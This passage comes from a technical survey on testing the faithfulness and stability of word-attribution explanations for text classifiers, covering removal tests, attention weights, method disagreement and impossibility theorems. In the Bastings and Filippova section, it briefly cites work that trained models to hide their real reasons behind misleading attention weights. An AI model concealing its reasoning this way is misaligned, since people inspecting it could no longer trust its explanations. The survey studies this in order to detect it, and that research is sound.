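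Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so the model's output for the mask depends largely on its starting weights. Suppose two models with different seeds both output 0.95 for "good", but one outputs 0.50 for the mask and the other 0.90. The leave-one-out score of "good" is then 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, even if the two models give the same output for every real word.

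In the retraining studies, some of the variation between seeds in LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out scores may come from how each model reacts to incomplete texts, not from which words it relies on in complete ones. LRP never removes words, so this can't explain why its scores vary. But a test that judges LRP by removing words is also affected by how the model reacts to incomplete texts.

To measure the effect, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Accuracy depended a lot on how they removed the words. For BERT on SST-2, it was up to 10.45 points lower when they replaced the words' vectors with zeros than when they used mask tokens. Both methods remove the same words, so a difference this large must come from how the model handles the replacement.

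### Retraining after each removal

One remedy is to retrain the classifier on the incomplete texts, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. The original version of this test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), comes from image research and has trouble with redundant words. Masking "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it" leaves enough for the retrained classifier to get the answer right, so a good explanation that identified "great" as important would seem to have failed.

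In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) solved this by explaining the texts again after each round of masking. They masked the top 10% of tokens in every text, retrained the classifier, computed new explanations, and repeated the process with another 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, so that "liked" is masked in the next round.

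They compared the resulting accuracy with that of classifiers trained on randomly masked texts. A score of 100 means that masking the first few tokens destroyed all the useful information at once, 0 means that the explanation did no better than random masking, and a negative score means that it did worse. These are the averages for RoBERTa over five seeds:

| Dataset | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
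|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SST sentences | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 puzzles | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 puzzles | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 puzzles | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients were the best of the three on reviews and sentence pairs but the worst on bAbI, a set of artificial stories with questions. Gradient saliency scored 25.4 on IMDB with RoBERTa but only 3.1 with a recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, so they could not recommend one method in general.

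Their result for IMDB contrasts with the removal test by You and colleagues, where integrated gradients on BERT did worse than the reverse order. The studies used different networks and baselines, and only one of them retrained, so it is hard to say which difference explains the contrast.

Retraining has a serious drawback for checking one particular classifier, because every round after the first tests a new classifier instead. Retraining also takes so much computation that Madsen and colleagues considered it infeasible for SHAP.

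Masking can also reveal the label. If an explanation picks out "bad" in unfavourable reviews, masking removes the word from them but leaves it in the favourable ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" signals a favourable review, which keeps its accuracy high. This makes a faithful explanation look worse than it is, but according to Madsen and colleagues it can't make an unfaithful one look better.

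### Classifiers that expect missing words

Another remedy is to include incomplete texts in the original training, so that the same classifier can be used, explained and tested. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, it also hardly mattered how they removed the words.

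Many explanations got worse scores on these models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered an ordinary BERT model's confidence by an average of 52 points, compared with 36 points for a model trained on incomplete texts. For integrated gradients, the drop shrank from 17 points to 12. An ordinary model's erratic response to missing words probably accounted for part of the apparent faithfulness.

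LIME beat integrated gradients on this test on all five datasets in the main results, with either kind of training. But when the test was to preserve the prediction by keeping only the best words, LIME usually lost to a random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the best one. The search optimises the test score directly, so it shows how far an explanation is from the best possible score, but it isn't a practical alternative to a full ranking of the words.

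Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. In each training batch for RoBERTa, they left half the texts complete and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. This did not hurt performance on complete texts in the 16 datasets they tried. They also tested statistically whether the network's internal activity on masked texts looked like its activity in training. It generally did after this training, but often did not after ordinary fine-tuning.

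They used the same scale as the retraining test, but signed explanations can score above 100, because removing only the words that support a label can push the model towards the opposite one. On SST-2, the scores were:

| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 171 | 55 |
| Integrated gradients | 106 | 45 |
| Gradient times input | −12 | 24 |
| Gradient saliency | no sign | 40 |

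Leave-one-out had a clear lead with signed scores, and methods that mask words were also the most faithful on the other datasets. But leave-one-out computes its scores by masking words, which is also how the test evaluates them. A method that measures nearly what the test measures has an advantage over one that doesn't, even if both describe the model equally well. Madsen and colleagues expected this lead, but they attribute it to the training, which makes masking a valid way to explain the model.

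The sign alone more than doubled the score for integrated gradients, so comparing a signed method with an unsigned one is not quite fair. LRP also gives signed scores, but they did not test it. You et al. found that AttnLRP beat leave-one-out on ordinary BERT models. That may be only because leave-one-out was measuring the models' reactions to strange texts, so the comparison is worth repeating on a model that expects missing words.

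### Comparing scores between models

Retraining and masked training do not make removal scores comparable between different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models of four words. The usual score for a text $x$ of $N$ words is the average drop in the output as the words disappear in order of importance:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without its top } i \text{ words})\big]$$

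Two models score the same four-word text by adding up the weights of its words. The first uses weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second uses 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1, and the weights explain each model perfectly. As the words are removed one at a time, from the highest weight to the lowest, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores better only because its model relies on fewer words.

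Redundancy also lowers the score. If either of two words is enough to produce 0.7 of the output and either of two others is enough to produce the remaining 0.3, no removal order can score above 0.6.

Their solution is to search for the lowest and highest scores that any order of the words could get on that model and text, and to place the explanation between them:

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

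Both linear models then get a perfect score of 1. The highest possible score differed just as much between trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, it was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

Across twelve models and eight attribution methods, excluding LRP, normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations but rarely changed how the methods ranked within a model. Conclusions about methods from older removal tests on a single model are therefore fairly safe from this objection. Edin and colleagues warn that retrained copies of one classifier can also have different limits. Anyone who deletes model 1's top words from a text and compares the effect on models 1 and 3 should normalise first, because otherwise a difference in how many words the models use could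 look like a difference in faithfulness.

The search takes about ten minutes for a 512-token text, and much longer for some datasets. The incomplete texts remain just as strange, so the search complements training on masked words rather than replacing it.

### Certain answers or realistic texts

No attribution method is best in all these tests. For BERT and its relatives, AttnLRP and gradient saliency have the best results in tests with a known answer, and there is little reason to use plain gradient times input. LIME and integrated gradients can do well, but their results vary a lot with the settings. AttnLRP has the best results on Llama, though on a grammatical task rather than classification.

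Tests with planted shortcuts are more reliable for showing that a method fails than for showing that it works. If a classifier depends entirely on two artificial tokens and an explanation ranks other words above them, the explanation is wrong about what mattered most. Passing is weaker evidence because a classifier may work quite differently on texts without a shortcut, as Madsen and colleagues objected in their retraining study. In an ordinary film review, many words each contribute a little, and dividing the credit among them is much harder than finding one token that determines the prediction.

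Removal tests can use real reviews, but they have no known answer. Researchers must instead decide what counts as removing a word and what the model should have seen in training, and different decisions favour different methods. A high removal score means that deleting the top words together had a large effect, but it doesn't show that each word's individual score was right.

Some studies have measured both stability and faithfulness on the same models. Zafar and colleagues ran removal tests on the classifiers whose explanations they compared across seeds, and Sakib and colleagues masked the top words before and after paraphrasing. Their averages can't show whether an explanation that changes with the seed is more likely to be unfaithful than one that stays the same. Hase and colleagues could have tested this, because they had ten BERT models for each of six datasets and versions trained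 to handle missing words. But in their main results, they used the ten seeds to estimate the uncertainty of the faithfulness scores and did not compare the explanations themselves.

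## Comparing attribution methods with one another

No attribution method performs best on every test of faithfulness, so users often have no firm reason to prefer one over another. This matters mainly when methods give different explanations of the same prediction. At least one explanation may be misleading, but the methods may also be measuring different things.

### Why long rankings seem to disagree

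Many comparisons use Kendall's $\tau$, which checks for every pair of words whether two explanations rank them in the same order. If $C$ pairs have the same order and $D$ pairs have opposite orders in a text of $n$ words,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) shows the weakness of Kendall's $\tau$ with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the other words scores that fall from 0.06 to 0.01. A reader would say that the two explanations agree. But $\tau$ is $(6-15)/21 = -0.43$, because 15 of the 21 word pairs consist of two unimportant words, and all 15 are reversed. The Pearson correlation of the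 same scores is 0.99.

Long texts make this worse. Suppose two methods rank the same five words highest, in the same order, and rank the rest at random. $\tau$ would be about 0.45 in a 20-word sentence but about 0.05 in a 200-word review, where only 985 of the 19,900 pairs include a top word.

Pearson correlation is less sensitive to the unimportant words, but a single high score can dominate it, as in the sentences with "John". Top-k overlap ignores the rest of the list, but depends on $k$. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs of methods that agreed little at first, agreement rose with $k$. Part of this rise is automatic, because the texts had 21 tokens on average, and two lists of 15 tokens out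 of 21 must share at least nine. But a small $k$ leaves out important words, as *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out.

Kamp and colleagues therefore let $k$ vary, selecting a word only if it scored higher than both its neighbours and higher than the text's average. This selected 4.5 words per text for SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed more with the other methods under this rule, but only slightly more than they did with $k$ fixed at 4 or 5, about as many words as people had marked.

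### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation because each word gets a positive weight and the weights add up to 1. The dispute about them began with the BiLSTM, a network older than BERT that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

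Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance. On IMDB reviews, the average correlation ($\tau$) of attention weights was about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. On posts about baseball, these averages were only 0.07 and 0.06. Low values of $\tau$ are hard to interpret for long texts, but by the same measure, gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated better with each other than with attention weights, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

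They also tested a simpler network in which each $h_t$ depends only on word $t$. The correlation between attention and gradients in this network was 0.60 to 0.79 on the classification tasks. Some of this agreement results from how they computed the gradients. They treated the attention weights as constants, so each word's gradient contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor. In a BiLSTM, $h_t$ also contains information from the surrounding words, so a high weight at one position need not mean that the word there matters.

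Their second argument was that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this by changing only those weights. In one unfavourable review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and an alternative set emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Over many texts, shuffling the weights often changed the output little, even when one word had most of the weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible but moved the output by no more than 0.01, and the difference was often close to the largest the measure allows. Hospital notes about patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telltale words determine the label.

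Suppose, for example, that the vectors for the three words in "what a waste" contribute −3.9, −4.0 and −4.1 to the score for a favourable review, because each vector already reflects the whole phrase. Any weighted average of these lies between −4.1 and −3.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.02, so changing which word gets the weight barely changes the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second argument. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, while Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for each text separately, without showing that any actual model would produce them. And even if another explanation exists, attention may still provide *an* explanation.

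"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four stricter tests. One was to retrain the model with all attention weights forced to be equal. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01. Attention contributes little there, so these datasets can't show whether it explains predictions. Another test was to train eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies from the seed alone. Attention was quite stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes it varied so much that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable.

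The third test used a new model trained to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On IMDB, one such model reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and their attention differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. So models can have quite different attention and nearly the same outputs, but changing the attention usually reduced accuracy more than the text-by-text search had suggested. SST was an exception, where attention could change with almost no loss of accuracy.

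Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and measured how well it classified the texts.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
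| Model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network, and the alternative weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that attention is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is faithful, because the test measures whether the weights pick out words that help predict the label, not whether the BiLSTM relied on those words. A dictionary of sentiment words might also help the simple network, even though it contains no information about how any BiLSTM works.

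Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply refuted Jain and Wallace's strongest claim, that alternative weights rule out attention as an explanation. But it upheld their warning, concluding that researchers who want the one true, faithful explanation should hesitate to use attention.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that the debate over attention as explanation focused on the wrong tool. Most participants wanted to tell a developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, and gradient methods, LRP and leave-one-out were designed for this. These methods account for the whole path from input to output, while attention weights describe one point on that path, where the vectors have already mixed information from several words. Attention weights also aren't much easier to obtain than gradients, which take one line of code to compute. Bastings and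 Filippova also cited an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them, so that the attention weights would hide the real reason for a decision.

This argument is persuasive for classifiers, but it doesn't settle which of the other methods the developer should use, and Bastings and Filippova decline to recommend one. They also accept that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense, and that studying what attention does inside a network is still worthwhile.

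People still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention scores for the sentences of a legal case, defends them with Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, and checks them by removing the highest-scoring sentences. The removal check supports the scores better than the argument does. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, attention to its mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Averaging over all attention heads could hide differences between them, but the results show that nearly the same average attention can accompany opposite outcomes.

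### From recurrent networks to transformers

If the other methods agreed with one another, they could at least serve as a common standard for judging attention. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they agree, using five methods, two types of network and 500 texts from each of five datasets. One of the methods, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations on the text with those on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. Two others, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, approximate SHAP values. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. The table shows the average $\tau$ for some pairs of methods.

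| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB | DistilBERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

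Across all five datasets, the average correlation between attribution methods was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding pairs that share most of their calculation. Attention correlated with these methods at 0.18 for the BiLSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT, so on DistilBERT it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another. All of them would fail Jain and Wallace's first test.

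The flaws of $\tau$ explain part of this. In the longer version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), nearly all the methods highlight "technically" in one sentence, yet the average $\tau$ is 0.01. But unimportant words can't be the whole explanation, because the same measure gave high values for the BiLSTM on the same datasets. The disagreement also remains with a different measure. Jukić and colleagues used Pearson correlation and found that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT correlated at only 0.20 to 0.27 on DistilBERT.

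Those values are similar to the 0.15 and 0.39 that Bogaert and colleagues found for LRP between retrained models. The models, texts and methods all differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that switching methods can change an explanation about as much as retraining the classifier.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanations. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought raw scores were not comparable between methods. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

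Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has the same rank and sign. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user.

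They used these measures to compare six methods on an LSTM that sorted news sentences into four topics with 91% accuracy. With $k=11$, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This overstates the disagreement. If one explanation ranks five words as A, B, C, D, E and another as E, A, B, C, D, their rank agreement is zero even though they contain the same words. Two random orders of the same 11 words would have a rank agreement of only 0.09 on average. Feature agreement is more informative, and it reached 0.61 between gradients and gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 for random lists.

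In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending. The model used seven features, such as age and number of previous offences, rather than text. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose, they preferred Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

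Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. Such an explanation may look wrong because it exposes a fault in the model.

Krishna and colleagues' best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements between methods with arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. It comes from 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no solution, and two used some measure of faithfulness. The figure suggests what was common practice in 2022, but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

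No comparable measurement of disagreement between methods on text classifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still describes such disagreement as routine. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead measures disagreement between pairs of *models* that make the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. Users comparing explanations from different methods should therefore first check that the explanations come from the same model.

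### Making the methods agree

Jukić and colleagues suspected that methods disagree because a network's internal vectors for different words become too similar, which makes it hard to trace importance back to single words. They added a penalty during training that keeps each word's vector $h_i$ close to its original embedding $e_i$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i - e_i\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. A second penalty discourages vectors that all point in nearly the same direction. For a BiLSTM that classified questions, the average Pearson correlation between four methods rose from 0.52 to 0.93 with the first penalty and 0.98 with the second. For DistilBERT on a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, it rose from 0.31 to 0.57 with the first and 0.48 with the second. On IMDB, the second penalty lowered the BiLSTM's correlation from 0.72 to 0.64. Accuracy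 generally stayed about the same.

Surprisingly, the methods agreed less on texts that the models learned easily than on ambiguous ones. The choice of method can therefore matter even when the prediction is easy.

The penalties produce a different model, so they can't be used to determine which explanation of the original model was right. The gain may also come from making the network simpler. If each vector stays close to its own word, the network behaves more like a linear model, for which most methods give the same scores anyway. Such a penalty could still be worth using if it makes the model easier to explain with little loss of accuracy.

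Averaging the outputs of several methods does not change the model, but the scores first need a common scale, and the average improves on the individual methods only if their errors tend to cancel out. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, integrated gradients gave the inputs (1, 0) and Shapley values gave (0.5, 0.5). The two methods define attribution differently, and their average, (0.75, 0.25), fits neither definition.

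### Shared errors and different questions

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model has only one true ranking of the words for each decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Neely and colleagues had questioned this assumption a year earlier, arguing that a ranking may capture only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings could be equally faithful. The example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ supports their view, because both answers follow from reasonable definitions of a contribution.

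Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both supposed to approximate Shapley values, yet their attributions barely agreed on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two methods are not interchangeable. But if both treat missing words in the same way, at least one must be a poor approximation.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a sequence of checks to determine whether two methods really disagree. Users should first check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words rather than word fragments. They should then compare the baselines and the treatment of missing words, and rerun each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the difference is approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement. By this standard, much of the published disagreement, for example between plain gradients and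 Kernel SHAP, is unsurprising.

Agreement is even harder to interpret, because methods can share an error. On the flat part of the function that rises to 1 and then levels off, the gradient and gradient times input both wrongly give the only input a score of zero. In Jukić and colleagues' experiments, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00 on the BiLSTM, so the second explanation added no independent evidence. Agreement between methods that work very differently, such as leave-one-out and LRP, is better evidence, though both could still be wrong.

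Comparing methods is still useful to someone who would otherwise see only one explanation. A data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. The applicant would want to know that the stated reason depended on the choice of method, even if nobody could say which method was right. A developer can also remove the disputed word, or a group of related words, to see which way the output moves.

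These comparisons did not include LRP, but its modest correlations with leave-one-out scores on BERT suggest that it would also disagree with other methods. Someone who relies on LRP could run leave-one-out on the same text and treat the attributions as uncertain for words where the two clearly differ.

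## What can be proved about stability

An experiment can show that particular methods gave unstable explanations, but only a proof can show that every possible method would. Three impossibility theorems set limits on all methods, each under assumptions that a text classifier may or may not meet.

### No single ranking fits every retrained model

Caraker and colleagues consider three properties one might want from a ranking of features by importance. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution score for the first is higher. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features without ties.

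The theorem assumes that two equally good models score some pair of features, $j$ and $k$, in opposite orders. Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it does so for both models. But one of the models gives $k$ the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model, which contradicts the assumption that it is faithful. The researchers also checked the proof by computer, using the language Lean.

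Under the published definitions, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Faithfulness requires $j$ above $k$ for one model and $k$ above $j$ for the other, which no stable ranking can satisfy. A tie is also unfaithful, because it doesn't put the higher-scoring feature first. Ties are faithful only under a weaker definition, which requires only that a ranking never reverse the order of a model's scores. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker definition later, when they count a tie as zero unfaithfulness.

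"Faithful" here also means agreement with the scores, whatever method produced them. If LRP produced the wrong scores for a model, a ranking that agreed with them would still count as faithful.

The proof is very short, and its main step is showing that there are models that rank two features in opposite orders. If the two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model produces another model that is exactly as accurate but has the two attribution scores swapped. If training favours neither feature, each order occurs half the time, so any fixed order is wrong for half the models.

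Correlation between the features is not enough, because they must also be about equally important. For a pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models, Caraker and colleagues estimate the share of models that reverse the usual order as

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% when there is no average gap, 16% when the gap equals the standard deviation and 2% when it is twice as large. In a dataset of tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 changed order 48% of the time. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance did so only 2% of the time.

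### From features to words in one text

The theorem is stated for global scores, which average a feature's importance over many inputs. The proof doesn't depend on this averaging, so it also applies to the scores of the words in a single text. The two linear models of the "superb" review meet the theorem's condition, so no complete ranking of the words in that review can match both models.

The argument for why opposite orders should be common is harder to apply to text classifiers. Swapping "superb" and "wonderful" inside a classifier preserves its accuracy only if people use the two words in the same contexts and equally often in favourable reviews. Fine-tuning runs with different seeds also all start from the same encoder, which already responds differently to the two words. Caraker and colleagues list training with built-in preferences among the exceptions to their theorem, so the theorem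 doesn't predict that near-synonyms will change places in half of all retrained BERT models. They describe their own test on DistilBERT as "preliminary evidence, not a formal extension".

They also argue that scores for single inputs are at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over inputs reduces the noise from retraining. This assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged, which need not be true. Suppose word A outscores word B by about 0.5 in one text, B outscores A by about 0.5 in another, and retraining changes these gaps by only about 0.1. The order within each text will practically never change. But the average gap over both texts is zero, so after retraining either word is equally likely to rank higher globally.

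Global scores can also be stable when the explanations of individual texts are not. In their newsgroup experiment, only two word pairs had a reversal rate above 10%, apparently over the whole collection, yet the top word was unstable in most posts. Checking global scores is therefore a poor substitute for checking the text in question.

### Averaging over many models

The way out that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train $M$ models with different seeds, average their scores, and report a tie where the remaining difference could be chance. If the models are independent, the variance of the average is $1/M$ of a single model's. To keep the risk of reversing a real difference below 5%, they need about

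$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. That is 11 models if the gap is half the standard deviation, but 271 if it is a tenth.

For the most unstable pair of tumour measurements, the formula gives about 120 as the number of models to average. The observed rate of reversals was 45% with one or ten models, 30% with 25 and zero with 50, where the formula predicts about 14%. The zero is probably an artefact, because the researchers had trained only 50 models and every average of 50 different models would have been the same.

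Averaging alone can't stabilise the order of two interchangeable features. The noise shrinks as $M$ grows, but the average difference shrinks with it, so the two features remain equally likely to come first. Reporting a tie makes the result stable. Even then, two groups of models may give different results for a borderline pair, with a tie from one group and an order from the other.

For whole explanations of a text, one can estimate the benefit from the correlation $r$ between two models' explanations. If the seeds are independent, the averages of two separate groups of $M$ models should have a correlation of roughly

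$$\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}$$

For the two French news articles that Bogaert and colleagues studied, $r$ was 0.15 and 0.39. With 25 models in each group, these correlations would rise to about 0.82 and 0.94. Training each group would take a little over three hours, at eight minutes per run.

Averaging loses the order of features within a tied group. Caraker and colleagues calculate the loss as $\log_2(m!)$ bits for $m$ interchangeable features, or 6.9 bits for five of them. They point out that this order would have changed with the seed anyway. But someone asking about one particular classifier may want to know its order. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing that model's own scores with a warning about their instability.

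The averaged explanation doesn't describe the deployed model. One could instead deploy all $M$ models and use the average of their output scores as the prediction. Integrated gradients and SHAP values of an averaged output are the averages of the individual explanations, so the averaged explanation would then describe the classifier in use. The same should be true of CP-LRP and AttnLRP, because the added averaging step is linear, but not necessarily of Chefer's version. However, every prediction would require running all $M$ models.

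### Explanations that tell a user what to change

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that two reasonable demands on an explanation can also conflict for a single model that never changes. The first is that the explanation vary continuously with the input, so that a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump. The second is that it provide recourse, meaning that the scores point in a direction that would get the user a sufficiently better result, if one is within reach.

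Their simplest example is the function $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2. Only an increase works at $x = 3$, so the attribution score must be positive there, and only a decrease works at $x = -3$, so the score must be negative. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. A continuous score must cross zero somewhere in that range, and a score of zero gives the user no direction even though both would help.

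The theorem extends this to any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs, apart from trivial cases. For each such measure, there is some continuous model for which no attribution method can meet both demands. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, but they prove that it does not arise in some. If the inputs that get the desired result form a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier, the nearest such input is always unique and moves continuously as the original input changes. As another solution, they suggest showing the user all the directions that work instead of one.

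The theorem barely applies directly to words. No text lies between "good" and "decent", and every function on a set of isolated points is continuous. A writer can't submit a vector halfway between two words, even though embeddings form a continuous space. LRP also comes with no guarantee of recourse, since a word's score is meant to show what the word contributed, not what to write instead.

The underlying idea still applies to texts. If either of two edits would reverse the classifier's decision, an explanation that names only one may switch to the other after a small rewording of the text. Listing both would avoid the switch.

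### Questions that SHAP and integrated gradients can't settle

Even with a perfectly stable score, a user may still have to guess how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. "Linear" means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

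The theorem covers questions about what happens when one feature changes within some range around the input. One such question is whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Another is whether the output reacts to the feature at all. The user may apply any rule that turns the scores into a yes or no, and the result is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the lowest probability that a rule returns "yes" across all models for which "yes" is correct, and specificity is defined the same way for "no". A rule with 80% sensitivity will also return "yes" about 80% of the time for some model where the correct answer is "no", so it does no better than answering at random with an 80% chance of "yes".

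An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 10. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the input. Completeness makes the feature's score 1 for both models. But increasing the feature from 10 to 11 raises A's output to 1.1 and, if B keeps falling, lowers B's to 0.8. The proof shows that such pairs always exist if the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. Neural networks easily meet the first condition.

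This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

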